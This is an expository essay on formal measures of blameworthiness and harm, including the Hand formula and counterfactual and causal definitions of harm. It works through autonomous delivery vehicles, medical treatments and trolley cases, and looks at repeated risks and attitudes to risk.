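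Each degree belongs to a particular outcome, and a 1 for five deaths is obviously worse than a 1 for one death, but the definition doesn't specify how much worse, so someone still has to decide. Rewording the outcome doesn't solve the problem either. Both choices score 0 for the outcome that somebody dies. For the outcome that at least two people die, leaving the lever alone scores 1 and pulling it scores 0. Many people want that ranking, but here it depends on a wording chosen to produce it.

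Counting deaths as costs works better. With N at 6, it reduces the score for pulling the lever to 1/6 and gives 5/6 for leaving the lever alone. But the score then reflects severity only through the cost of the alternative. If the other track is empty, an agent scores 1 whether it lets the trolley kill five people or crush five umbrellas.

### The Hand formula

Negligence law has a simple way to include severity, which comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour belonging to the United States government, broke loose in New York Harbor after men from a tug adjusted the lines holding a row of barges. It hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and the barge sank. The barge's attendant had been ashore since the previous afternoon. If he had been on board, he could have called for help in time to keep the barge afloat.

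In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether his absence was a fault on the part of the barge's owner. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, and Hand thought it fair to require somebody on board during the working hours of daylight.

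A precaution usually reduces the probability of a loss without eliminating it, so for the delivery vehicle we replace P with the probability difference, δ. The loss from an injury must be in the same units as the costs.

| Precaution | Fall in the probability of injury | Expected loss avoided if L = 5,000 | Expected loss avoided if L = 10,000 | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow instead of keeping speed | 0.008 | 40 | 80 | 2 |
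| Stop instead of slowing | 0.0015 | 7.5 | 15 | 8 |

The vehicle has a duty to slow once the loss exceeds 250, and a duty to stop once it exceeds about 5,333. So at a loss of 5,000 it has to slow but not stop, and at 10,000 it has to stop. Over this whole range, the degrees of blameworthiness (with N = 12) stay at 0.0067 for keeping speed, 0.0005 for slowing and 0 for stopping.

One has to ask whether each further precaution is worth its own extra cost, or else choose the action with the lowest total of expected loss and cost. When L is 5,000, the totals are 50 for keeping speed, 12 for slowing and 12.5 for stopping, so slowing has the lowest total. Comparing stopping only with keeping speed would make stopping seem a duty, because it avoids an expected loss of 47.5 at a cost of 10, but slowing alone would avoid most of that loss.

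The Hand formula determines whether an agent fell short, but not by how much. It also takes L as given. That was reasonable for a cargo of flour, which had a market price. But how much a person has lost depends on what we compare their condition with, and competing definitions of harm make different comparisons.

### Harm compared with a default action

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so a doctor who chooses Treatment 2 over Treatment 1 has degree of blameworthiness 0 for a patient's death. Yet doctors prefer Treatment 1, because Treatment 2 kills some people who would have lived without it.

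To capture this, Richens and colleagues compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. Let a be the action taken, ā the default action, x the circumstances (such as the patient's medical history), y the actual outcome, and U the person's utility. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* if ā, given a, x and y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)),

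where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. The expected harm of an action is the average of h over the outcomes it might have.

If a patient's utility is 1 for surviving and 0 for dying, the expected harm of a treatment is the probability that the patient dies with it and would have lived without it. In Richens and colleagues' model, half of patients are robust enough to survive untreated, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2, and these traits are independent. Treatment 1 never kills a robust patient, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills robust patients who are allergic to it, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

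These figures depend on more than the recovery rates. If every allergic patient belonged to the half who would die untreated, Treatment 2 would still cure 80% of patients, but its expected harm would be 0. A trial that recorded only how many patients survived could not distinguish the two situations, so the definition needs a causal model.

Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, while Treatment 2 has 0.4 and 0.1. The gain is 0.3 either way. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore accepts one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. To make it more reluctant, Richens and colleagues replace the utility with

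V = U − λh,

where λ is the agent's harm aversion. Any λ above 0 favours Treatment 1.

In a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with no drug as the default, raising λ from 0 to 100 lowers the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. Near the dose with the greatest average effect, the last small improvements in symptoms bring a lot of harm, so giving up 2% of the effect removes 90% of the expected harm.

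A second theorem concerns changes in how actions lead to outcomes. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They prove that, under a mild condition on the person's preferences, some such change would make maximising expected utility strictly harmful. The condition is roughly that, for at least one action other than the default, which of the two is better depends on their outcomes.

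The theorem applies only to ties, like the one between the two treatments. No alternative can have more expected utility than the action that maximises it, so the alternative in the definition must have exactly the same expected utility. An agent could avoid the harm by choosing the tied action with the least expected harm.

Another theorem extends the result to every objective that scores only the circumstances, the action and the outcome, provided there are at least two alternatives to the default. This includes a reward trained on human feedback to penalise harmful treatments. The failure can be worse than a tie. In one altered version of the drug model, an objective that penalises variable results picks a dose with lower expected utility and more expected harm than the dose that maximises utility. Both theorems prove that a damaging change exists, but not that it is likely.

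### Harm as falling below a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default *utility* instead of a default action. It represents how well off the person could reasonably expect to be. An action harms somebody if it meets two conditions:

1. The actual outcome has a lower utility for that person than the default.
2. Taking this action instead of some alternative caused the actual outcome instead of a better one.

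Causation here follows Halpern's 2015 definition, so an event can harm someone even when something else was about to do the same damage, as with Billy's rock. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, a man dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The heart attack harmed him because, if we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack.

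The default utility separates harming people from failing to benefit them. If a man considers giving his friend a set of golf clubs but keeps them, the friend is worse off than he might have been. The friend had no reason to expect the clubs, though, so not getting them doesn't put him below the default. A waiter who gets no tip may have been harmed in the United States, where customers normally tip, but not in a country where they don't.

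Beckers and colleagues also discuss an autonomous car approaching a stationary car on a highway. It will hit that car in eight seconds, but its rules allow the driver ten seconds to take control, so it steers into the safety fence without alerting him. The driver is hurt, though much less badly than he would have been if the cars had collided. Let his utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car, with a default utility of 1.

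Suppose the car could only steer into the fence or do nothing. The first condition holds because 0.5 is below 1. For the second, we hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary car. If it had also not steered into the fence, the driver would have been unhurt, so steering caused his injury and the car harmed him.

Many people will object to this because doing nothing would have been worse. Beckers and colleagues therefore define *strict* harm, which also requires that the alternative, with nothing held fixed, would not have left the person worse off. Steering was not strictly harmful, so the manufacturer can say that its car harmed the driver but was justified in doing so.

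The driver disagrees, saying that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved around the obstacle and escaped injury. If the model includes alerting him as an option and he is right about his driving, steering was strictly harmful. The definition doesn't settle whether either condition holds, so the two sides need to argue about those. The degree of blameworthiness for his injury also depends on which options the model includes. It is 0 with the original two, and positive if alerting him is added, as long as that had some chance of working.

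Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn this into an amount. With d for the default utility, u(o) for the utility of the actual outcome and u(o′) for that of the better outcome, the harm is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

and they take the largest value over all the alternatives and better outcomes that meet the causal condition. The car did the driver 0.5 units of harm. By Richens and colleagues' measure, with doing nothing as the default action, it did him no harm and 0.5 units of good.

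### The dispute over baselines

The two definitions also disagree about the treatments. Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every alternative. By their definition, Treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, including patients the disease would otherwise have killed, so its expected harm is 0.2. Treatment 1 leaves 20% of patients to die, and 80% of those would have survived with Treatment 2, so its expected harm is 0.16.

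The same method gives an expected harm of 0.46 for leaving patients untreated, because half of them die and at least one of the treatments would have saved 92% of those who die.

| Choice | Recovery rate | Expected harm, compared with no treatment | Expected harm, compared with being cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.20 |

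Richens and colleagues object to the 0.16 because nobody who takes Treatment 1 is worse off than they would have been untreated. We would normally call such a drug less effective for some patients, not harmful to them. Beckers and colleagues object to the 0 for no treatment because a doctor who left every patient untreated would then harm nobody, which would make neglect preferable to Treatment 2.

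The second objection works against a rule that minimises harm and ignores everything else, but Richens and colleagues propose a different rule. Under theirs, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so no treatment scores higher only if λ is above 3. *Quantifying Harm* connects this to a debate in precision medicine, where Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl seem to favour treating a patient only if the probability of benefit is more than (1 + λ) times the probability of harm. For Treatment 2 these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, so the cut-off for λ is again 3. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the standard practice, which is the same rule with λ = 0.

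Default actions have a more serious problem. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in the journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a doctor who prescribes a standard, reliable drug to a patient who turns out to have a rare and severe allergy. If the default is to follow standard practice, the harm is 0, because the doctor did just that. Richens and colleagues reply that no action is harmful compared with itself, and that anyone who wants to know whether the drug hurt the patient should use no treatment as the default. Beckers and colleagues answer that a default has little purpose if any action can serve as one.

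Default utilities are open to a similar complaint. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing them and expect reasonable people to disagree. Medication might keep a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery would either cure him fully, with a utility of 1, or kill him. If the default is full health, surgery has the lower expected harm as long as it succeeds more often than it fails. If the default is 0.5, because he has got used to his condition, staying on the medication does not harm him, and surgery always has the higher expected harm.

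At the blind crossing, whoever chooses the default action has a lot of power over the expected harm. If the default is to keep speed, a vehicle that keeps its speed has an expected harm of 0, however many people it hits. If the default is to stop, the same vehicle has an expected harm of 0.0095 times the loss from an injury. A default utility seems safer here, since almost everyone would agree that people crossing a road can expect to get across unhurt.

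Default utilities can also miss harm when the victim is compensated. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a thief takes money from a man, and a sympathetic colleague gives him the same amount. The man ends up at his default utility, so he counts as unharmed under the causal definition, though the theft surely harmed him. Beckers and colleagues respond that harm is a morally neutral notion, which applies to forest fires as well as to thieves, and that blame is a separate question. But if a measure of blame uses their definition, a delivery company could reduce its blame for scraping parked cars by paying for every repair, as it ought to, without driving any more carefully.

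When someone else is about to harm a person anyway, Richens and colleagues can reach the same answers as the causal definition by counting only some of the routes by which an action affects that person. Suppose Alice steals a man's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. If we ignore the effect of Alice's theft on what Eve did, Alice harmed him. If a woman shoots a man to spare him death by torture, they think we should count the effect of the shooting on whether he is tortured, and then she did not harm him. These answers fit most people's intuitions, but in both cases the analyst has to know the desired answer before choosing the routes. The causal definition has a fixed rule, but it gives odd results in other cases. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if he tries, and another will fire if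 he doesn't. The soldier would have died either way, but under the causal definition the officer harmed him by staying on the bank.

### Combining harm with cost

Beckers and colleagues say in *Quantifying Harm* that an account of moral responsibility that joins harm and blame still needs to be developed. The two combinations below are simple constructions from the parts already described, not published proposals. They show what anyone developing such an account would have to decide.

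The more obvious one replaces the probability difference with a difference in expected harm and leaves everything else alone:

blame = max over a′ of max(0, H(a) − H(a′)) × (N − extra cost of a′) / N,

where H is expected harm and the extra cost is 0 if a′ is cheaper. This improves on δ for the two treatments. A doctor who gives Treatment 2 instead of Treatment 1, at no difference in cost, scores 0.1 with the counterfactual measure of harm and 0.04 with the causal one.

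At the crossing, let H be the probability of injury times the loss L, with being unhurt as the baseline. Every score is then L times the old degree of blameworthiness. A vehicle gets a higher score for risking a death than for risking a scratch, but the cost of stopping reduces the blame for slowing by the same proportion in both cases, which is two thirds when N = 12.

The other construction lets N depend on the stakes. Suppose N is the expected harm that the alternative would avoid, H(a) − H(a′). Multiplying this by the mitigation factor leaves

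blame = max over a′ of max(0, H(a) − H(a′) − extra cost of a′).

An alternative now stops counting exactly where the Hand formula would no longer require it. This drops Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition that N must exceed every cost, as did the earlier suggestion of a cut-off. The table compares the scores. Stopping has a score of 0 in every case.

| Loss from an injury | Action | Degree of blameworthiness, N = 12 | Harm difference, N = 12 | Harm difference, N set by the stakes |
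|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Keep speed | 0.0067 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 50 | Slow | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 5,000 | Keep speed | 0.0067 | 33.3 | 38 |
| 5,000 | Slow | 0.0005 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 10,000 | Keep speed | 0.0067 | 66.7 | 85 |
| 10,000 | Slow | 0.0005 | 5 | 7 |

Only the last column matches the Hand formula on when the vehicle has done enough. It also explains the result at the other crossing, where slowing cost 5, reduced the risk only from 0.010 to 0.008, and still scored worse than keeping speed. With L at 2,000, slowing scores worse, at 11 against 10 for keeping speed, because it costs more than the harm it prevents. With L at 5,000, slowing prevents more harm than it costs and scores better, at 35 against 40.

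The drawback of this agreement is that the agent's own sacrifices get no extra weight. If Bob's life and Tom's are each worth 100, Bob scores 0 for letting Tom die rather than dying to save him, which is what most people would want. But if Bob could have saved five people by dying, he scores 500 − 100 = 400, and few of us would blame him so heavily. Multiplying the agent's own costs by some number k before subtracting them would bring Bob's score back to 0 if k were 5 or more. A vehicle has no life of its own, so its makers would need some other reason to set k above 1, such as a special duty to the passenger.

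Both constructions also depend on the disputed choice of baseline. In the trolley problem, suppose that pulling the lever costs nothing and that everyone's default is to stay alive. Under the causal definition, doing nothing causes five units of harm and pulling the lever causes one, so doing nothing scores 4 and pulling the lever scores 0. The counterfactual measure, with doing nothing as the default action, assigns no harm to doing nothing and one unit to pulling the lever. The scores are then 0 and 1, which reverses the ranking.

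A default utility can produce this reversal too. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues consider a hospital that could kill a healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients. They take everyone's current state of health as the default and conclude that leaving the passer-by alone harms nobody. But the patients will then die, which is worse than their current state, so the conclusion holds only if the patients' default includes the course of their illnesses. By the same reasoning, the default for the five people on the track could include the approaching trolley.

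Beckers and colleagues protect the passer-by in another way. They add up the harm to everyone, then add a penalty if an identifiable group, which may be a single person, suffers much more than the average. The person on the other track could count as such a group, and a penalty equivalent to more than four deaths would make pulling the lever worse than letting five people die. The size of the penalty determines how many people must be saved to justify killing one.

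Finally, adding causal harm to the measure of blame can make it conflict with the interests of the potential victims. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, a military drone has to decide whether to bomb a camp. There are two camps nearby, one of refugees and one of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees, and the drone cannot tell which one it has found. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that it has found the rebels' camp, and that we count only the harm to the refugees.

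| Choice | Probability that the refugees die | Expected causal harm to each refugee |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Do not bomb | 1 | 0.4 |

Bombing gives the refugees their only chance of survival, so δ for bombing is 0. But if the drone bombs them, it causes their deaths, even though the rebels would have killed them anyway. If it holds back, its inaction causes their deaths only if bombing would have saved them. Under a measure based on expected causal harm, the drone's blame for bombing is therefore 0.2 for each refugee if the costs are equal, and its blame for holding back is 0.

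This is the same conflict as in Beckers's case of the two switches, where reducing the chance of an explosion meant increasing the chance of causing one. If the rebels' attack were certain, the refugees would have good reason to want the drone to bomb. In practice nobody could be that sure, and a drone that overestimated the danger from the rebels could kill people who would otherwise have lived.

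## Small probabilities, repeated exposure and attitudes to risk

If costs stay the same, the degree of blameworthiness is proportional to probability, so it falls to a tenth when every action becomes ten times less likely to lead to the outcome. Someone who takes a one-in-a-million chance of destroying a city therefore gets a degree of at most 0.000001, even if refraining would have cost nothing. Bob's degree for refusing to die for Tom was about 0.01, ten thousand times as high.

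Multiplying by the size of the harm corrects much of this. If the city has a million inhabitants, the expected number of deaths is one, so a measure based on expected harm scores the gamble the same as killing one person for certain. Some people would blame the gambler far more than someone who killed one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* mentions the opposite worry, that maximising expected utility may give implausible weight to tiny chances of enormous outcomes such as human extinction. Proportionality is easiest to accept when the worst result is limited and the agent takes the risk only once, but a delivery vehicle takes the same risk every day.

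### One crossing and a thousand

Suppose the vehicle slows at 1,000 crossings and the risks are independent. The probability of at least one injury is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.865. If it stops every time, the probability is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.394.

Slowing has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.0005 when each crossing is judged separately. If we instead treat the 1,000 crossings as a single choice of policy, the costs are 1,000 times higher, so N has to rise too. Scaling it in proportion gives 12,000. Stopping costs 8,000 more than slowing, so slowing's degree of blameworthiness is (0.865 − 0.394) × 4,000/12,000, or about 0.157, roughly 300 times the figure for one crossing.

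Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that an agent might carry out a sequence of actions determined by a strategy, rather than a single action, and they say that this has no impact on their framework. Their definition applies in both cases, but it can rank the options differently when applied to a whole strategy than when applied to each action separately.

| Crossings | P(at least one injury): keep speed | Slow | Stop | Degree: keep speed | Degree: slow |
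|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0067 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.181 | 0.049 | 0.377 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.865 | 0.394 | 0.113 | 0.157 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

At 1,000 crossings, slowing scores worse than keeping speed, although it causes two injuries on average and keeping speed causes ten. A vehicle that keeps its speed is almost certain to injure somebody, and slowing would only reduce that probability to 0.865. At 10,000 crossings an injury is nearly certain even if the vehicle always stops, so the scores fall almost to zero. An operator could therefore reduce its blame by driving more. (The table leaves out policies that treat some crossings differently from others. Including them raises the score for keeping speed at 1,000 crossings to about 0.144, which is still below the score for slowing.)

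The problem is that the outcome "at least one injury" counts ten injuries the same as one. If we use the expected number of injuries instead, the score is 8 × 10/12, or about 6.7, for keeping speed and 1.5 × 4/12, or 0.5, for slowing. These are exactly 1,000 times the scores for one crossing, so the ranking of the three policies no longer depends on the unit of judgement.

There are good reasons to assess either a single action or the whole policy. An investigator who wants to know why a vehicle hit somebody has to judge what it did on that occasion, with the information it had then. But the makers chose one policy for every crossing, and a risk that looks negligible each time can add up to injuries they could have predicted. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, says that whether to assess actions singly or together can depend on whether each is a necessary part of a series that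 is justified as a whole.

A sequence of choices can also raise the question of whether harm from earlier choices matters. In *Ethics and Expectations*, Lazar describes a trolley that will kill whoever is on the main track unless someone pulls a lever. The lever sends it at random either to a track where it stops or round a loop, where it kills whoever is there and returns to the junction. Suppose there are five people on the main track, one new person on the loop each time, nobody on the stopping track, and an even chance of each result. Always pulling the lever kills one person on average, compared with five if nobody pulls it. But if the first six pulls all send the trolley round the loop, six people are dead, and pulling again still leads to fewer expected deaths than not pulling. A measure that counts only the effects of the next action ignores those six deaths. Lazar thinks such moral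 "sunk costs" should sometimes affect what an agent may do next.

The calculation for 1,000 crossings also assumes that the risks are independent. Suppose instead that they all come from a single software fault. In the extreme case, there is a 0.002 chance that slowing injures somebody at every crossing and a 0.998 chance that it injures nobody. The expected number of injuries is still two, but the probability of at least one is only 0.002. If stopping likewise has a shared risk of 0.0005, the degree for slowing falls back from 0.157 to 0.0005, though most people would dread the shared fault more than the independent risks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper, argues that agents built on the same underlying AI model are exposed to a common shock of this kind, and that making the fleet larger does not reduce that exposure.

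### Ignoring small risks and exaggerating them

Expected harm counts every injury, but Beckers and colleagues think it can still give unreasonable answers. In an example from *Quantifying Harm*, a manufacturer must choose how fast its driverless cars travel. The chance of a fatal accident is one in a million per trip at the speed limit and one in two million at 80% of the limit. The passenger gets a utility of 1 for a safe, quick trip, 0.9 for a safe, slower one and −1,000,000 for dying. The default utility is 1.

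Under their definition, driving at the speed limit has an expected harm of about 0.5, because on one trip in two million the car kills someone who would have survived at the lower speed. Driving slower has an expected harm of about 0.1, because nearly every trip takes longer than necessary. The car should therefore drive slower. But in the example, most people would rather buy a car that drives at the limit, even after they learn the figures.

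To match this preference, Beckers and colleagues replace each probability with a weight:

weighted expected harm = Σ w(P(s)) × harm in s,

where s ranges over the possible circumstances and w turns a probability into a number between 0 and 1. If people treat one in two million as 0 and 999,999 in a million as 1, the weighted harm of driving at the limit is 0 and that of driving slower is 0.1.

People can also give small probabilities too much weight. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, which according to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer significantly increased deaths. A common explanation is that people underweight rare events when they rely on their own experience and overweight them when they rely on a description. After a recent disaster, however, experience can also lead people to overweight them.

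Beckers and colleagues use this to resolve a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross about three events:

- one person dies prematurely;
- five million people have moderate headaches;
- five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death.

Most people seem to think the death is worse than the headaches, the headaches are worse than the risk, and the risk is worse than the death, which is a circular ranking. But Norcross makes the risk seem minor by having people drive to the pharmacy for headache tablets, and grave by exposing a city to poisonous gas. Beckers and colleagues conclude that people weigh the same probability differently in each story, so their ranking is not circular.

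People may well reach these judgements that way, but that is a weak reason for a manufacturer to copy them. If its cars make 100 million trips a year, driving at the limit kills about 50 more people, and a weight of 0 leaves all of those deaths out of the calculation. Beckers and colleagues suspect that underweighting may sometimes reflect a real preference, because people accept higher risks from activities they consider part of normal life. Such a preference could justify a risk to passengers who want to arrive sooner, but it is a weaker justification for a risk to pedestrians, who get nothing from the faster trip.

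Richens and colleagues object that it is unclear how to choose the weights systematically. Lazar's criticism of ignoring improbable states also applies here. The result depends on how finely the modeller divides the possibilities, since any state can be split until each part is improbable enough to ignore. If the weights instead exaggerate small probabilities, splitting a hazard increases its total weight. Suppose w(p) is the square root of p. A single hazard with a probability of 0.0001 gets a weight of 0.01, but if the modeller lists it as 100 separate hazards of 0.000001 each, their weights total 0.1.

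Lazar therefore prefers to discount every outcome in proportion to its probability. He admits this is surprisingly hard to justify. Graham Oddie and Peter Milne thought it obvious that an extra 0.01 of probability should matter equally whether it is added to 0.1 or to 0.9, but Lazar dismisses this as insistence without argument. His own reason is that adjusting the values can achieve anything that adjusting the probabilities can, and moral considerations belong in the values. If dying in a gas leak is worse than dying on the road, the modeller should give it a lower utility.

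### Adding up risks to different people

When more than one person is at risk, Beckers and colleagues add up the weighted harm to each, but they doubt that the total is enough. A policy that harms 1,000 people out of 100,000 seems worse if the victims all belong to one poor minority than if they are effectively random. The penalty that protected the hospital's passer-by addresses this for any group that the modeller has listed in advance. A listed group could even be the residents of one neighbourhood, in which case a delivery company that sent all its vehicles through it could incur the penalty without causing more injuries in total. If every available policy harms some listed group, the comparison uses only the totals.

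Some philosophers reject adding up in this way. *Deontology*, in Lazar's sense, includes the view that it can be wrong to produce the best outcome and permissible to produce a worse one. Many deontologists think that no number of headaches could outweigh a life, but Lazar shows that this view is difficult to extend to risk. A patient who might die without treatment might also survive without it, and then there would be no life to set against the headaches. The headaches therefore count for something, and enough of them could outweigh a risk of death. Anyone who lets passengers' delays offset a small risk of killing a pedestrian accepts a trade of this kind.

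Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, consider theories that allow an action against someone who is sufficiently unlikely to be innocent. Such a theory might allow acting against X and acting against Y separately, even though the chance that at least one of them is innocent is too high to allow acting against both. They answer that constraints protect individual people, not sums of people. Applied to the crossings, this suggests asking who bears the risk. If the vehicle meets different people each time, each faces only a small risk. If the same resident is at risk at all 1,000 crossings, she faces a total probability of 0.865, and the low risk at each crossing is no reason to reassure her. The individualist answer is less satisfying for the makers, who know that somebody will probably get hurt in either case.

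### Is imposing a risk wrong in itself?

If a vehicle speeds through a crossing when nobody is there, it is unclear whether anyone has a complaint. On one view, risks matter only because of the harm they may cause, so a risk that causes none wrongs nobody. On another, exposing people to danger treats them badly even if no harm follows. Lazar's *Anton's Game* (2016) includes independent moral reasons against imposing risks among the issues that a simple expected-value approach raises.

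*Duty and Doubt* develops a related idea. It argues that when a soldier kills an innocent person, the killing is more wrongful the more likely it was, when she acted, that the victim was innocent, because taking a bigger risk shows the victim more disrespect. Probability therefore counts twice, since a higher risk makes the harm more likely and also makes it a worse wrong if it happens.

The formula can represent risk as a wrong if the modeller defines the outcome as exposure to the risk. Suppose the outcome is that the vehicle drives in a way that has more than a 0.005 chance of injuring somebody. Keeping speed is certain to bring this about and slowing is certain to avoid it, so δ is 1. With N = 12, the degree for keeping speed rises from 0.0067 to 10/12, or about 0.83. The result depends heavily on the cut-off of 0.005. Lazar points out that many of us drive past other people at lethal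 speeds to get a bar of chocolate, and without some cut-off every journey, including these, would count.

### Costs that are only likely

Bob was certain to die if he saved Tom, but most rescuers face only a chance of death. For such cases, Lazar proposes that an action is permissible, given what the agent knows, if no other action is better in expectation. It is also permissible if each better action would either have an unreasonable extra expected cost to the agent or be better only because it benefits the agent. A one-in-a-hundred chance of death then counts as a hundredth of the cost of dying.

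Lazar (2017), in *Deontological Decision Theory and Agent-Centered Options*, argues that changing the values of outcomes cannot produce such permissions and that the decision rule itself has to change. Three trolley cases in *Duty and Doubt* help to explain why:

- You may divert a trolley from ten people onto a track where it will kill two.
- If one trolley threatens ten strangers and another threatens your son, and you can stop only one, you may save your son.
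- You may not save your son by diverting a trolley onto two people.

Lazar distinguishes how far a reason can *justify* an action from how far it can *require* one. Saving ten people can justify killing two, but it cannot require you to let your son die. The duty not to kill two people can require that. The distinction avoids a conclusion that would follow if reasons were ranked on a single scale. Saving ten would then matter more than not killing two, and saving your son would matter more than saving ten, so you would be permitted to kill two people to save him.

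His rule also exposes a flaw in the blame formula. Suppose Bob can attempt a rescue that kills him with probability p and saves Tom with the same probability. Bob's expected loss and Tom's expected gain shrink together, so if Bob may refuse when p is 1, he should presumably be free to refuse whatever p is. With a cost of 100 for Bob's life and N = 101, his degree of blameworthiness for refusing is

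p × (101 − 100p)/101.

This is about 0.01 when p is 1, 0.25 when p is 0.5, and 0.01 again when p is 0.01. Bob gets 25 times as much blame for refusing a 50% chance of death as for refusing certain death, although the exchange is one life for one life in both cases. This happens because N stays at 101 while the stakes shrink. If N equals the expected harm that the rescue would avoid, and the two lives count equally, his score is 0 for every p.

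### Whose attitude to risk?

The calculations so far treat two gambles alike if they have the same expected value, but most people don't. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) compare a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but nearly everyone would see them as very different bets, even if the amounts are units of utility. They cite experiments and field studies in which most people were at least somewhat risk averse in most situations.

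The wording of the outcome can unintentionally build such an attitude into the blame formula. In another of Lazar's examples, a villain makes an agent choose between a coin and a die, and will kill everyone if the agent refuses. If the coin lands heads, he kills Alf and Betty, and if it lands tails, he kills nobody. If the die is even, he kills Alf, and if it is odd, he kills Betty. The expected number of deaths is one either way. For the outcome that somebody dies, rolling the die has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.5 and tossing the coin has 0, so this wording favours the option that might avoid any death. For the outcome that both die, the scores are reversed, so this wording favours the option that avoids the worst case.

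Risk aversion also makes it matter again whether we judge one crossing or a whole fleet. Johanna Thoma makes the general point in an LSE post, *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021). With self-driving cars, we can ask how a single car should drive given how the others behave, or which driving styles would be safest for everyone together. She argues that these two perspectives can lead to different decisions whenever there is risk, even if the cars don't affect one another.

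In the delivery vehicle example, where an injury counts as a loss of 5,000, the expected total of harm and cost was 12 for slowing and 12.5 for stopping. Someone who considers a single crossing and gives the bad outcome 10% extra weight gets 13 for slowing and 12.75 for stopping, so the vehicle should stop. Over a million independent crossings, slowing injures about 2,000 people, with a standard deviation of only 45, so a manufacturer considering the whole fleet has almost no uncertainty to be averse to. Stopping would prevent about 1,500 of those injuries, worth 7.5 million, at an extra cost of 8 million, so the vehicles should slow.

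In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma considers machines that are not morally responsible themselves but whose choices risk severe harm. In the abstract for a talk of the same title at the Global Priorities Institute, she adds that people tend to have inconsistent attitudes to small and large gambles. This inconsistency violates expected utility theory, but the theory doesn't determine which attitude to correct, so regulators cannot simply tell programmers to copy human caution.

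Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish AI agents that act as proxies for their users, and should share their attitudes to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitudes developers set or limit. Neither model takes into account the attitudes of the pedestrian put at risk. Lazar describes a natural view on which people may take any reasonable attitude to their own risks, but must follow other people's attitudes when putting those people at risk. Lara Buchak would defer to the most risk-averse person affected, within reason. Lazar is unsure about this, and thinks that caution should also increase with the severity of the worst case. A vehicle would then have to be more cautious around a school than around a row of parked cars, beyond what the expected harm already requires.

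### Luck in the outcome

Two vehicles keep their speed at the same blind crossing on different days. One injures a pedestrian, while the road is empty for the other. Both have a degree of blameworthiness of 0.0067, because the calculation uses only the probabilities before the act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blameworthiness as one ingredient of moral responsibility, alongside causation and intention. Only one vehicle caused an injury, so an account that combined all three could still treat the two differently.

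People also seem to judge wrongness and blame differently. In *Crime and Punishment* (2008), the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that people judged whether an action was wrong or permissible mainly by the agent's beliefs and desires. Their judgements of blame and punishment also depended on whether the agent had caused harm. Despite its name, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure is therefore closer to how people judge wrongness than to how they assign blame.

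Cushman also found that people judged a failed attempt to cause harm more leniently if the harm then came about in another way than if it never happened. This is hard to explain by what the person deserved, since the attempt was the same. Perhaps people look for someone to hold responsible for the harm and lose interest in the failed attempt once they find another cause.

Lazar takes almost the opposite view, that a person who kills someone by accident, with no way of knowing the danger, has still breached a duty to the victim but may be fully excused. On that view, luck can affect whether an agent did wrong without changing how much the agent is to blame.

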